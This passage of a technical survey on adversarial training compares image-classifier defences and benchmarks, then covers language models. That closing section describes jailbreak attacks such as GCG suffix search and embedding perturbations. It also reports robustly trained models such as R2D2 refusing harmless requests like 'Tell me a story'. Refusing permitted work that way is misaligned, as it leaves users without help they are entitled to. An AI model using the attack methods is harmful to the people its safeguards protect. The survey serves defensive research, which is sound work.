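where the cross-entropy covers both clean and altered images and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If an attack changes the toy classifier's logits from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 4, 0), the squared distance is 8. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that cross-entropy teaches the model only that both photographs show pandas. The penalty adds the information that the altered photograph is more like its own original than like some other panda.

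With the penalty, the lowest white-box accuracy across a suite of one-step and multi-step attacks rose to 27.9%. The attacks had budgets up to 16/255 and took at most ten steps, and all of them targeted a random or least-likely class.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the networks that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number of attack steps in the released code from 20 to 100. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps with random targets. The networks assigned the target label to 98.6% of images, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. A non-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

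Plots of the loss around individual images suggested why the shorter attacks had failed. Logit pairing had sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, with lower loss close to the original image, so gradient steps took longer to reach a harmful change. Harmful changes still existed, and at a budget of 16/255 the network was about as vulnerable as one with ordinary training.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the use of targets. In the min-max objective, the attack raises the loss on the true label, whereas logit pairing used training examples that lower the loss on some other label. They pointed out that the advice from Athalye and colleagues was about evaluating attacks and doesn't apply to training or to showing that a defence is secure. Resisting attacks with random targets is easier than preventing every misclassification.

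This objection is sound, but it can't explain the collapse, because the released network also failed against random targets. The more likely cause is a search that stopped too early. There is also some doubt about what Engstrom and colleagues refuted, because Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released networks but replied that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased ones.

### Feature denoising

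The next defense to claim a large gain on ImageNet held up much better against longer attacks. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that a small change to the pixels produces noise in a network's internal features. They added blocks that reduce this noise and trained the network adversarially. It scored 55.7% against ten-step PGD, twice the figure claimed for logit pairing, and 42.6% against 2,000 steps. It also came first in a 2018 competition, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers unknown to the defenders, about ten points ahead of the runner-up.

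Gowal and colleagues later tested two of these networks with MultiTargeted, which attacks towards several wrong classes in turn. Both were ResNet-152 models trained on random targets with a budget of 16/255, but only one had the denoising blocks. The denoising network did better against ordinary non-targeted PGD, but the two did equally well against MultiTargeted with the same number of gradient steps. The denoising network was still more accurate on clean images, with 66.8% against 64.1% on the first thousand test images.

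Gowal and colleagues say that this need not contradict the original results, which came from attacks towards random targets. For example, suppose an attacker can make the plain network assign a photograph to any of 500 of the 999 wrong classes, but can make the denoising network assign it to only 50. An attack towards a random target then succeeds about half the time on the plain network and about 5% of the time on the denoising one, but an attacker who tries every class succeeds on both.

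Ordinary PGD tends to miss more mistakes when few wrong classes are reachable, which may be why it favoured the denoising network.

The blocks seem to help against targeted attacks, but in these tests they gave no protection against non-targeted ones. Both networks still had some robustness to non-targeted attacks even though their training had used only random targets, so targeted training has some value against non-targeted attacks.

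### Why two ImageNet scores may not be comparable

Other ImageNet studies use a non-targeted attack with a budget of 4/255. The random target makes the attack at 16/255 easier to resist, so the smaller budget does not necessarily make these studies' scores easier to achieve.

A model's scores on non-targeted and random-target tests can differ widely. Suppose that a change of 3/255 makes the model classify a picture of a malamute as a husky, but even 16/255 can't make it choose anything other than another sled dog. The model fails the non-targeted test on this picture at 4/255, but it will almost always pass the random-target test at 16/255. A picture of a strawberry might have no similar class nearby. The model could classify it correctly under every attack at 4/255, but an attacker might be able to change the label to almost anything at 16/255.

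A test set of malamutes would score close to 0% in the non-targeted test and close to 100% in the targeted test, while a set of strawberries would do the opposite. There is no fixed conversion between the two scores because their relationship depends on how the network's classes are arranged around each image.

If each attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, accuracy under random-target attacks at 16/255 and accuracy under non-targeted attacks at 4/255 are both upper limits on accuracy under non-targeted attacks at 16/255, which have the larger budget and can succeed with any wrong class. A network that scores 43% on the first test and 40% on the second would therefore score at most 40% under non-targeted attacks at 16/255. If one network has only the first score and another has only the second, they can't be ranked until someone runs the same test on both.

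### A direct comparison on CIFAR-10

The ImageNet studies changed the network, the loss and the number of steps along with the target, so it is hard to tell from them what the target alone does. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, varied the target while keeping the training method the same. They used a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

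| Method | Target in training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | None | 85.1% | 51.5% |
| PGD training | Random | About 88% | 45.9% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| TRADES | Random | 86.0% | 52.3% |

Using random targets in PGD training lowered robust accuracy by 5.58 points and raised clean accuracy by almost 3 points. A developer would expect roughly this result from a weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, a random target is the easiest of the nine wrong classes only one time in nine, so many of the training examples are milder than those from a non-targeted search.

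TRADES lost only 0.76 points. Levi and Kontorovich don't report the spread between runs, so a loss that small could be chance. TRADES may depend less on finding the worst example because it learns from clean images through cross-entropy and from altered ones only by comparing outputs. That could explain the difference, but the experiments don't test it.

Levi and Kontorovich tried random targets because their own method, double boundary adversarial training (DBAT), puts altered images in separate classes. A model for CIFAR-10 has 20 outputs instead of 10, and learns to label an altered cat "adversarial cat". In use, the model takes the larger of the two probabilities for each original class, so "adversarial cat" counts as "cat". The idea is that two simple boundaries may be easier to learn than one complicated boundary around both clean and altered cats.

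In this set-up, a non-targeted attack can fail to cause a mistake, because the easiest way to lower the probability of "cat" may be to raise that of "adversarial cat", which isn't an error. Choosing a random target from the other 18 outputs avoids this problem. Levi and Kontorovich also expected random targets to produce more varied examples, which should help the model learn what altered cats have in common.

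With random targets, DBAT reached 95.0% clean accuracy, close to an ordinary network's 95.4%, but only 40.1% under AutoAttack. Least-likely targets raised clean accuracy further and lowered robust accuracy, while a non-targeted attack did the reverse. As with PGD training, more harmful examples increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

In DBAT, Levi and Kontorovich could also move along this trade-off by changing the weight of the altered images in the loss. Raising it from 1 to 8, still with random targets, gave 92.6% clean accuracy and 45.9% under AutoAttack. A developer who sees both scores change after switching targets should therefore check whether a simpler setting would have the same effect.

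DBAT's robust accuracy also depends unusually strongly on the attack used to test it. It scored 54.6% under PGD, slightly above PGD training, but dropped 14.5 points under AutoAttack, compared with 2.9 for PGD training. Levi and Kontorovich attribute this to the new classes, which the model learned from PGD examples and which may therefore work better against PGD than against other attacks.

### Aiming at the class that matters

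Choosing target classes at random gives each wrong class an equal share of the training, but the risk is seldom equal across classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured robust accuracy separately for each class on six datasets. The largest gaps between classes were 40 to 50 percentage points on datasets such as CIFAR-10, and up to 80 points among 12 classes sampled from ImageNet. Even on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, the gap was 6 points.

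These gaps show that an average can hide classes with very little protection, though they don't show which wrong classes the attacks reached. Suppose an image is only at real risk of being mistaken for one similar class. On CIFAR-10, a rule that picks targets at random would choose that class about 22 times in 200 passes through the data. On ImageNet, it would have less than a 10% chance of choosing it even once in 100 passes. An attack aimed at another class may sometimes reach the similar one by accident, but a developer would do better to choose the target deliberately.

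*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) targets the most confusing class, which is similar to the nearest rule. It needs only one attack per image, so it adds almost no computation to ordinary targeted training. However, the attack may be unable to reach the nearest class, as with class D in the earlier linear example.

The alternative is to run a targeted attack toward every class and then choose among the results. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) do this during training with BETA ("best targeted attack"), which they present as a correction to the min-max objective itself.

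### The argument for BETA

Developers want to reduce the number of mistakes, but the error on each example jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no useful gradient. Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy instead. This is safe for the weight update because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it also limits the number of mistakes.

Cross-entropy is an unreliable substitute for classification error in the attack, because raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. An attack can find the highest cross-entropy within the perturbation budget and still miss a perturbation that would have caused a mistake.

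With ten classes, an example from Robey and colleagues works as follows. One allowed change to the input leaves the model with 11% on the correct class, "panda", 9% on another class and 10% on each of the other eight. The model is still right, although its cross-entropy is 2.21. A second allowed change leaves it with 49% on "panda" and 51% on "gibbon", which makes the model wrong but gives a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change and misses the adversarial example.

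The problem can grow with the number of classes. A model with $K$ classes can classify an image correctly while giving the true class a probability only just above $1/K$, so the loss on a correctly classified image can be almost $\ln K$. This is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The loss on a misclassified image can be as low as $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so a loss between $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$ is possible whether the model is right or wrong. With two classes, this range disappears.

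Robey and colleagues therefore give the attack and the weight update different objectives. The attack maximises the margin of a wrong class over the correct one, and the update minimises cross-entropy at the point the attack finds:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(x+\delta^*,\, y;\, \theta)\right], \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \max_{j \ne y}\; \left(z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\right)$$

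A zero-sum game is one in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. The usual min-max objective is zero-sum because both sides use the same loss, but the new objective is not, which explains the paper's title.

According to the BETA theorem, if the largest margin is positive, the change that produces it is an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative, no change within the budget makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. This holds for any network, but it assumes that the largest margin has been found, and on a deep network the search can fail. The MultiTargeted theorem guarantees that gradient steps will find the maximum, but only for models that are linear within the budget.

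### How BETA trains, and what it costs

For each image in a batch, BETA does the following:

1. Start a separate perturbation for every wrong class.
2. For each class $j$, take several gradient steps that raise $z_j - z_y$, bringing the result back within the budget and the valid pixel range after each step.
3. Compare the final margins and keep the perturbation with the largest one.
4. Update the weights on that altered image, using cross-entropy and the true label.

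In the linear example with classes A, B, C and D, BETA would target each of the three wrong classes and reach margins of 0.4 for B, −1.4 for C and −0.1 for D. It would keep the example for B, the only one that fools the model, and train on it with the label A.

BETA requires much more computation than PGD training. With ten steps per attack, it takes 90 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image before each weight update, compared with 10 for PGD training. Including the update, this is about eight times as much work. On ImageNet the factor would be around 900. The searches are independent, so a developer with enough processors can run them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same. Attacking only the wrong classes with the highest logits, as MultiTargeted can, would reduce it.

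Robey and colleagues report that BETA training gives about the same robustness on CIFAR-10 as standard adversarial training and avoids robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robust accuracy on new images. When used to evaluate robustness, BETA's attack matched AutoAttack on strong CIFAR-10 models. The attack used 30 steps and a single start for this comparison, according to Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Over nine classes, that makes 270 gradient steps per image, whereas the targeted PGD attack in AutoAttack takes 900 on its own.

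Comparable robustness is a modest result for eight times the computation, if the usual objective is as flawed as the argument suggests. This may be because the flaw seldom matters in practice. In the AutoAttack results, the cross-entropy attack missed very few adversarial examples on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. It missed far more on some other networks, where a better attack in training might make more difference.

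Robey and colleagues conclude from BETA's results that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong loss in the attack. But on CIFAR-10, BETA also runs nine searches per example, one for each wrong class, while PGD runs one, so the wider search could be responsible instead. Running the same nine targeted searches with cross-entropy would help separate the two explanations.

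## Comparing the categories and choosing among them

A table that collects results from many papers can make a small difference between two methods look large. Bai and colleagues list CIFAR-10 accuracies of 84.03% for TRADES and 45.80% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. But the TRADES figure comes from a ten-step attack of Carlini and Wagner's type, and the other from twenty-step PGD. The table also lists different networks for the two methods.

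The gap between TRADES and PGD training shrinks as the conditions become more alike. In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results for the two published networks, TRADES was 9.1 points ahead, though the networks still came from different training set-ups. *Robust Alignment* reran both methods in one codebase on the same wide residual network. TRADES reached 51.9% robust accuracy and PGD training reached 51.0%, but TRADES's clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

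### What has to match

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if seven things are the same:

- The dataset. In the tests of Pan and Yao, PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 19.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.
- The network. Moving PGD training from ResNet-18 to a wide residual network added 4.2 points in *Robust Alignment*, more than any change of method did on either network.
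- Extra data, including synthetic images. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces an older RobustBench table whose top two models trained on 50 million synthetic images. The "extra data" column marks both as having none.
- The norm. The CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* average 53.4% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 and 76.4% under $\ell_2$ attacks at 0.5.
- The budget. Lin tested ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at four budgets, and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.0% at the smallest to 11.5% at the largest.
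- The test attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* presents a small component that rescales a network's internal signals. It added 9.5 points to PGD training under twenty-step PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack.
- The choice of checkpoint. Because of robust overfitting, the best saved weights may score far higher than the last ones. Choosing them on the test images would inflate the score.

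Papers can also define the score differently. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union" robustness as the average of the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ scores, not as the share of images classified correctly under every attack. Averaging would give the MSD network of Maini and colleagues a score of 56.2%, although it classifies at most 48.0% of the images correctly under both attacks.

Some defences need more than a standard test. RobustBench excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop to classify an image, because such defences often obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, in case new defences adapt to AutoAttack.

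### Results under matched conditions

*Robust Alignment* gives one of the cleaner comparisons. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | Wide network, clean | Wide network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
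| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| MART | 77.9% | 46.7% | 82.8% | 50.9% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |

Cons-AT penalises differences between the outputs for two attacked copies of an image, each cropped or otherwise varied differently. RAAT, the new method in *Robust Alignment*, uses a smaller perturbation budget for training images close to the decision boundary. It also penalises differences between the output for a blend of two altered copies and a blend of their outputs. The smaller budget is based on an experiment in which weakening the attack on images near the boundary hardly changed robustness, while weakening it on the other images reduced robustness a lot.

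MART's advantage over PGD training also depends on the attack used to test it. On ResNet-18, MART beat PGD training by 1.8 points under ten-step PGD, but the two were level under AutoAttack, and MART's clean accuracy was 5 points lower.

Even these baselines differ between papers. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD at 8/255 scored 46.7% here, but 44.3% both in the tests of the rescaling component and in those of Pan and Yao. That 2.4-point difference is larger than the gap between any two methods in the table on either network. A new method therefore needs a baseline rerun alongside it rather than a figure copied from an earlier paper.

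*Robust Alignment* also has longer comparisons that borrow some figures from earlier papers. The same CIFAR-100 result for MMA, 60.6% clean and 18.4% robust, appears under ResNet-18 in one table and PreActResNet-18 in another, so at least one of the labels is doubtful, and the CIFAR-10 comparison calls for caution too. On CIFAR-10, the best version of RAAT scores 51.7% and PGD training with weight averaging scores 49.9%, which is higher than several newer methods, including MMA.

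### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

Papers on robust training usually report the robust model's clean accuracy, but seldom that of an ordinary model of the same design. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for 186 RobustBench models on four benchmarks. It subtracts an ordinary model's accuracy from the robust model's clean accuracy, using several reference models: the best published, the median, the best up to the same year, and one with the same architecture.

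The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. It covers 184 models, but 94 of them had no published figure, so the comparison uses a related architecture for those instead. The table includes only the direct matches.

| Benchmark | Direct matches | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
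| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

For directly matched CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, *VanillaBench* reports a gap of 4.8 to 7.8 points in a figure caption but 2.2 to 15.8 points in its detailed table. The table is the better guide because its average gap of 7.9 points lies outside the caption's range.

Two robust models scored higher than the ordinary models they were compared with, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result depends on a stand-in for the matching ordinary model, and every robust model with a direct match on that benchmark lost at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet comparison uses a direct match, but many of the ImageNet baselines were trained with an older recipe, so a better-trained ordinary model might outscore the robust one.

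### Who leads the benchmarks, and why

As of July 2026, the newest entry in RobustBench dated from 2024, and one method, MeanSparse, led all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
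| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% |

MeanSparse edits a network's internal features after adversarial training has finished, so it isn't a crafting strategy. Most of the CIFAR-10 score was there before that step, since Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had reached 73.7% with the same architecture in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

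The model that scored about 74% was trained with a 2019 recipe, using the TRADES loss on examples crafted with ten PGD steps of 2/255. In *Robust Alignment*, TRADES scored 51.9% with a smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10 images. The 22-point difference came mostly from a larger network and 500 million training samples, nearly all synthetic, though weight averaging and other training details account for some of it. By comparison, changing the method under matched conditions moved the score by about a point.

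The computation grew accordingly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in training as

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images processed, counting repeats. A hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make $D$ equal to 5 million. For a network of 53 million weights, that comes to about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The record run took more than $10^{21}$, or roughly 500 times as many.

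Pan and Yao are wary of scores that depend on so much synthetic data. As the synthetic set grows, it may come to include images very close to the test images, which would make the model look more robust than it is. They therefore ban outside data from their benchmark.

### Scaling, and a ceiling near 90%

To find out how far more computation could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of wide residual network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on synthetic sets of different sizes and quality. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

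$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, while $E$ depends on neither. Better synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$. For good synthetic data, the best network size grows with computation to the power 0.48 and the best amount of data grows with computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, the best network is therefore about 9 times as large and the best number of images about 11 times as large.

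Earlier record-holding networks were too large for the computation used to train them. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the previous leader, which had 267 million. A developer can also train more to get a smaller network that runs faster. Halving the network from its best size takes only about 10% more training computation, though by the formula above that means training on about 2.2 times as many images.

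Extrapolated a long way, the fitted curve levels off near 90% accuracy with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times the scale of the record run.

A small study with people gives some independent support. AutoAttack made the best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled these altered images and got about 64% right on average. If people are assumed to label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy is 90.5%.

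Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 altered images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong answer. If the benchmark left out the invalid images, the network's score would rise from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Three researchers are a small sample, and nobody checked whether people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly. Still, the study casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 always preserves the correct label. A claimed robust accuracy well above 90% at this perturbation size would more likely result from a weak test than from a better defence.

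More training data doesn't help equally in every setting. Zimmerli and colleagues tested models on visible changes, most of them without adversarial training. SigLIP had about 155 times as much training data as DINOv2 but only nearly matched the best DINOv2 model. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how carefully developers selected the data.

### The main families side by side

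The table summarizes the main families and the results from earlier sections. Cost is a multiple of ordinary training unless the cell gives another basis. Gains are for CIFAR-10 unless the row lists another dataset, and they are not comparable across rows because each has its own baseline and test.

| Family | Threat model | Crafting | Target rule | Relative cost | Measured gain | Known failure |
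|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | Usually $\ell_\infty$, white-box | One gradient step, usually from a random start | None | About 2 | Best methods within 0.5 points of PGD | Catastrophic overfitting |
| PGD training | One norm, white-box | 7 to 10 steps | None | 7 to 11 | From near zero to 44–51% with ResNet-18 | Robust overfitting, lower clean accuracy |
| TRADES | One norm, white-box | PGD on the difference in outputs | None | Similar to PGD | About 1 to 3 points over PGD | Often lower clean accuracy than PGD |
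| Budget per image | One norm, white-box | PGD with a stored budget | None | 2 or 3 PGD runs per image | Clean +4.1, robust −1.2 | Weak at large budgets on ImageNet |
| Several norms (MSD) | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$, white-box | The best of three candidate steps, repeated | None | PGD plus extra loss checks | Worst case 47.0%, up from 15.6% | Slightly weaker under $\ell_\infty$ alone |
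| Ensemble adversarial training | Black-box, no queries | One step, partly on frozen networks | Not fixed | About 1.5 times the passes of one-step | ImageNet error under transfer 33.4%, down from 40.8% | Strong white-box attacks |
| One random target | One norm, white-box | PGD towards one wrong class | Random | Same as PGD | Clean +3, robust −5.6 | Random-target tests overstate robustness |
| Every target (BETA) | One norm, white-box | One PGD run per wrong class | All | About 8 times PGD for ten classes | Similar robustness, no robust overfitting | Cost grows with the number of classes |
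| Probabilistic | Random changes | 100 slightly noisy gradient steps | None | About 100 | +3.6 points under large random changes | 13.3 points weaker under PGD |

### Choosing on a fixed budget

Suppose a service sorts small photographs, much like those in CIFAR-10, into ten classes. The developer has two hours on the kind of GPU that Pan and Yao used. Attackers will probably alter 5% of the photographs, and a mistake on an altered photograph does as much harm as ten mistakes on unaltered ones.

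The threat model is the best starting point because it rules out the most options. In this case, the attackers can change any pixel slightly and can query the service, so the developer chooses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and a white-box attacker. These choices exclude ensemble adversarial training. Any wrong label does harm, which is a reason to avoid random targets. Attacking every class would take about eight times as long as PGD.

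Next, decide whether adversarial training is worthwhile at all. The expected harm per 100 photographs is

$$95 \times (1 - \text{clean accuracy}) + 50 \times (1 - \text{robust accuracy})$$

where the 50 is five altered photographs with a weight of ten each. An ordinary ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of about 93.0%. If every attack on it succeeds, the harm is 6.6 + 50, or 56.6.

The developer chooses the network and the data before the crafting method, since they can matter more. A WideResNet-34-10 would add about 4 points of robust accuracy and 2.5 of clean accuracy to PGD training, but it needs 12 times as much computation per image as ResNet-18. Even a one-step run that takes 45 minutes on ResNet-18 would take around nine hours on the larger network, so the developer stays with ResNet-18. A ready-made set of synthetic images is worth trying, because one pass through 5 million different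 images takes no more training computation than 100 passes through 50,000.

Only then does the crafting method come in. These are some of Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, with the harm worked out from the formula:

| Method | Clean | Robust | Minutes | Full runs in two hours | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 | 1 | 41.5 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 | 2 | 43.0 |
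| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 | 2 | 43.4 |
| GAT | 85.1% | 49.2% | 48 | 2 | 39.6 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 30 | 3 | 44.2 |

All but the first are one-step methods. LIET removes label information from training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, GAT uses guided adversarial examples to smooth the loss, and FGSM-RS-CS is designed to converge more smoothly.

GAT is the best choice here. PGD, NuAT and LIET all have higher robust accuracy, but GAT's higher clean accuracy matters more because 95% of the photographs are unaltered. PGD would do less harm than GAT if attackers altered more than about 17% of the photographs, and an ordinary network would do less harm than GAT if they altered less than about 1.6%.

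The best choice could change with the dataset or perturbation budget. On CIFAR-100, GAT's robust accuracy was 4.8 points lower than that of PGD with weight averaging, but its clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher. Pan had to retune a one-step method for CIFAR-100. On the same dataset, Lin found that N-FGSM was within about a point of ten-step PGD at three budgets, but at the largest budget N-FGSM scored 0.0% and PGD scored 4.1%. Memory can also limit the choice. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 gigabytes, while PGD training needed 4.6.

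The developer can use the rest of the two hours to repeat the GAT run with a different random seed and check whether the result is stable. The developer should use held-out images to choose which checkpoint to keep, and run AutoAttack on the test images only afterward. Pan and Yao's GAT networks scored 53.8% under fifty-step PGD and 49.2% under AutoAttack. A much larger drop between the two attacks on the service's own photographs would be a sign of gradient masking.

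## The same choices in language models

A language model can respond acceptably to a request for help with a crime in many ways, so the request has no single correct label, unlike a photograph of a panda. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) describes the goal as output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. The attacker also has fewer limits and can rewrite a request completely as long as the reply is harmful, whereas an altered photograph of a panda must still show a panda.

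A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but can only replace, remove or add tokens. PGD needs to make small numerical changes, which are possible only inside the model. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its layers turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called activations.

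### Targets made of text

The loss on a reply is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a harmful request $x$, a safe reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$, a non-targeted attack is a change chosen to lower the probability of $y$, and a targeted attack is one chosen to raise the probability of $\hat y$.

Every answer except the true label is a mistake for a classifier, but most alternatives to a particular refusal are harmless in text. A non-targeted attack can therefore raise a language model's loss without making the model less safe. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with "Sorry, I can't do that" 90% of the time, a reworded refusal 9% of the time, and a harmful answer 1% of the time. A non-targeted attack could change the first two probabilities to 10% and 89%, which would raise the loss on the original refusal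 from 0.11 to 2.30 but leave the chance of a harmful answer at 1%. A targeted attack that raised that chance to 40% would make the model much less safe.

Targeted attacks have a different weakness. An attack can fail to produce $\hat y$ and still get another harmful reply. Testers therefore use a grader, usually another language model, to judge whether a reply is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful reply, so a lower rate is better for the defender.

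### Searching over tokens

The most direct way to craft a training example is to search for extra tokens that make the harmful reply likely. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $10^{90}$ possibilities. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common attack, uses gradients to find promising token swaps and must then run the model to test them.

R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) trains on suffixes from this search and reuses old ones to save time. Even so, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needed 2,570 forward and backward passes per example, and that one batch took 1,568 seconds on a single processor. The paper's own method needed 20 passes per example and 3.2 seconds per batch.

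### Perturbing the embeddings: CAT and CAPO

The method of Xhonneux and colleagues, continuous adversarial training (CAT), leaves the tokens alone and adds a small change to the embedding of each one. The attack takes ten gradient steps that raise the probability of the harmful reply, and keeps each token's change within an $\ell_2$ budget. The model then trains on

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{towards the safe reply}} + \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away from the harmful reply}}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}\Big]$$

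where $x+\delta$ stands for the request with altered embeddings, and $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary question and its answer. The first two terms form the adversarial loss. Image classifiers usually train only towards the true label, whereas CAT also trains away from the attacker's target.

If the attacked model gives the safe reply a probability of 10% and the harmful one 40%, the adversarial loss is 2.30 − 0.92, or 1.39. If an update changes these probabilities to 60% and 1%, the loss falls to −4.09. The second term has no lower limit, since every tenfold cut in the harmful reply's probability lowers the loss by another 2.30. CAT therefore uses cut-offs that shrink a term's gradient to a thousandth once the term passes a set value. The utility term discourages the model from keeping the adversarial loss low by refusing every request.

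The preference-based form, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), drops the utility data and compares the model with its original version $p_0$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)} - \log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

(The published formula has a leading minus sign, which fits the logarithmic loss of an earlier method but not this squared one.) With β = 0.25, the target for $h$ is 2. If the original model found the safe reply 10 times as likely as the harmful one without an attack, CAPO's target under attack is about 74 times as likely. Exceeding the target raises the loss, so training pushes the model less toward refusing everything. A smaller β raises the target, and in the experiments it gave more robustness and less utility.

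Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. On Zephyr-7B, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 training and 10% after CAT training. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 requests, so the true success rate could still be about 7%. The attacks in training seem to matter, because CAPO training without them did not make Gemma more robust. Training with one attack step instead of ten gave about the same robustness and slightly lower utility.

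The reported reduction in computation depends on whether passes or processor hours are counted. Over a whole training run, R2D2 took 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. In a later comparison, R2D2 took more than 700 times as many passes as a related method, but only about 36 times as many processor hours.

### When a robust model refuses too much

R2D2 had learned to recognise the style of its training requests. It refused "Tell me a story" because the harmful requests in its training data were also short commands, but it answered some harmful requests that began politely. Xhonneux and colleagues found some of the same behaviour in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless commands.

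A model can refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. These benchmarks had missed the problem because they normally leave out the formatting that marks a conversation with a user, while the safety tests include it. Xhonneux and colleagues added 40 harmless commands, written in the same style as the harmful ones and presented with the conversation formatting.

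### A budget that no user can type

The CAT budget was 5% to 10% of the average size of a token's embedding. If all embeddings had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the nearest other token would be 1.41 away, or about 28 times a budget of 0.05. Real embeddings vary in length and angle, but an altered embedding will still rarely match any token. Only an attacker who has the model's weights can feed such an input to it directly.

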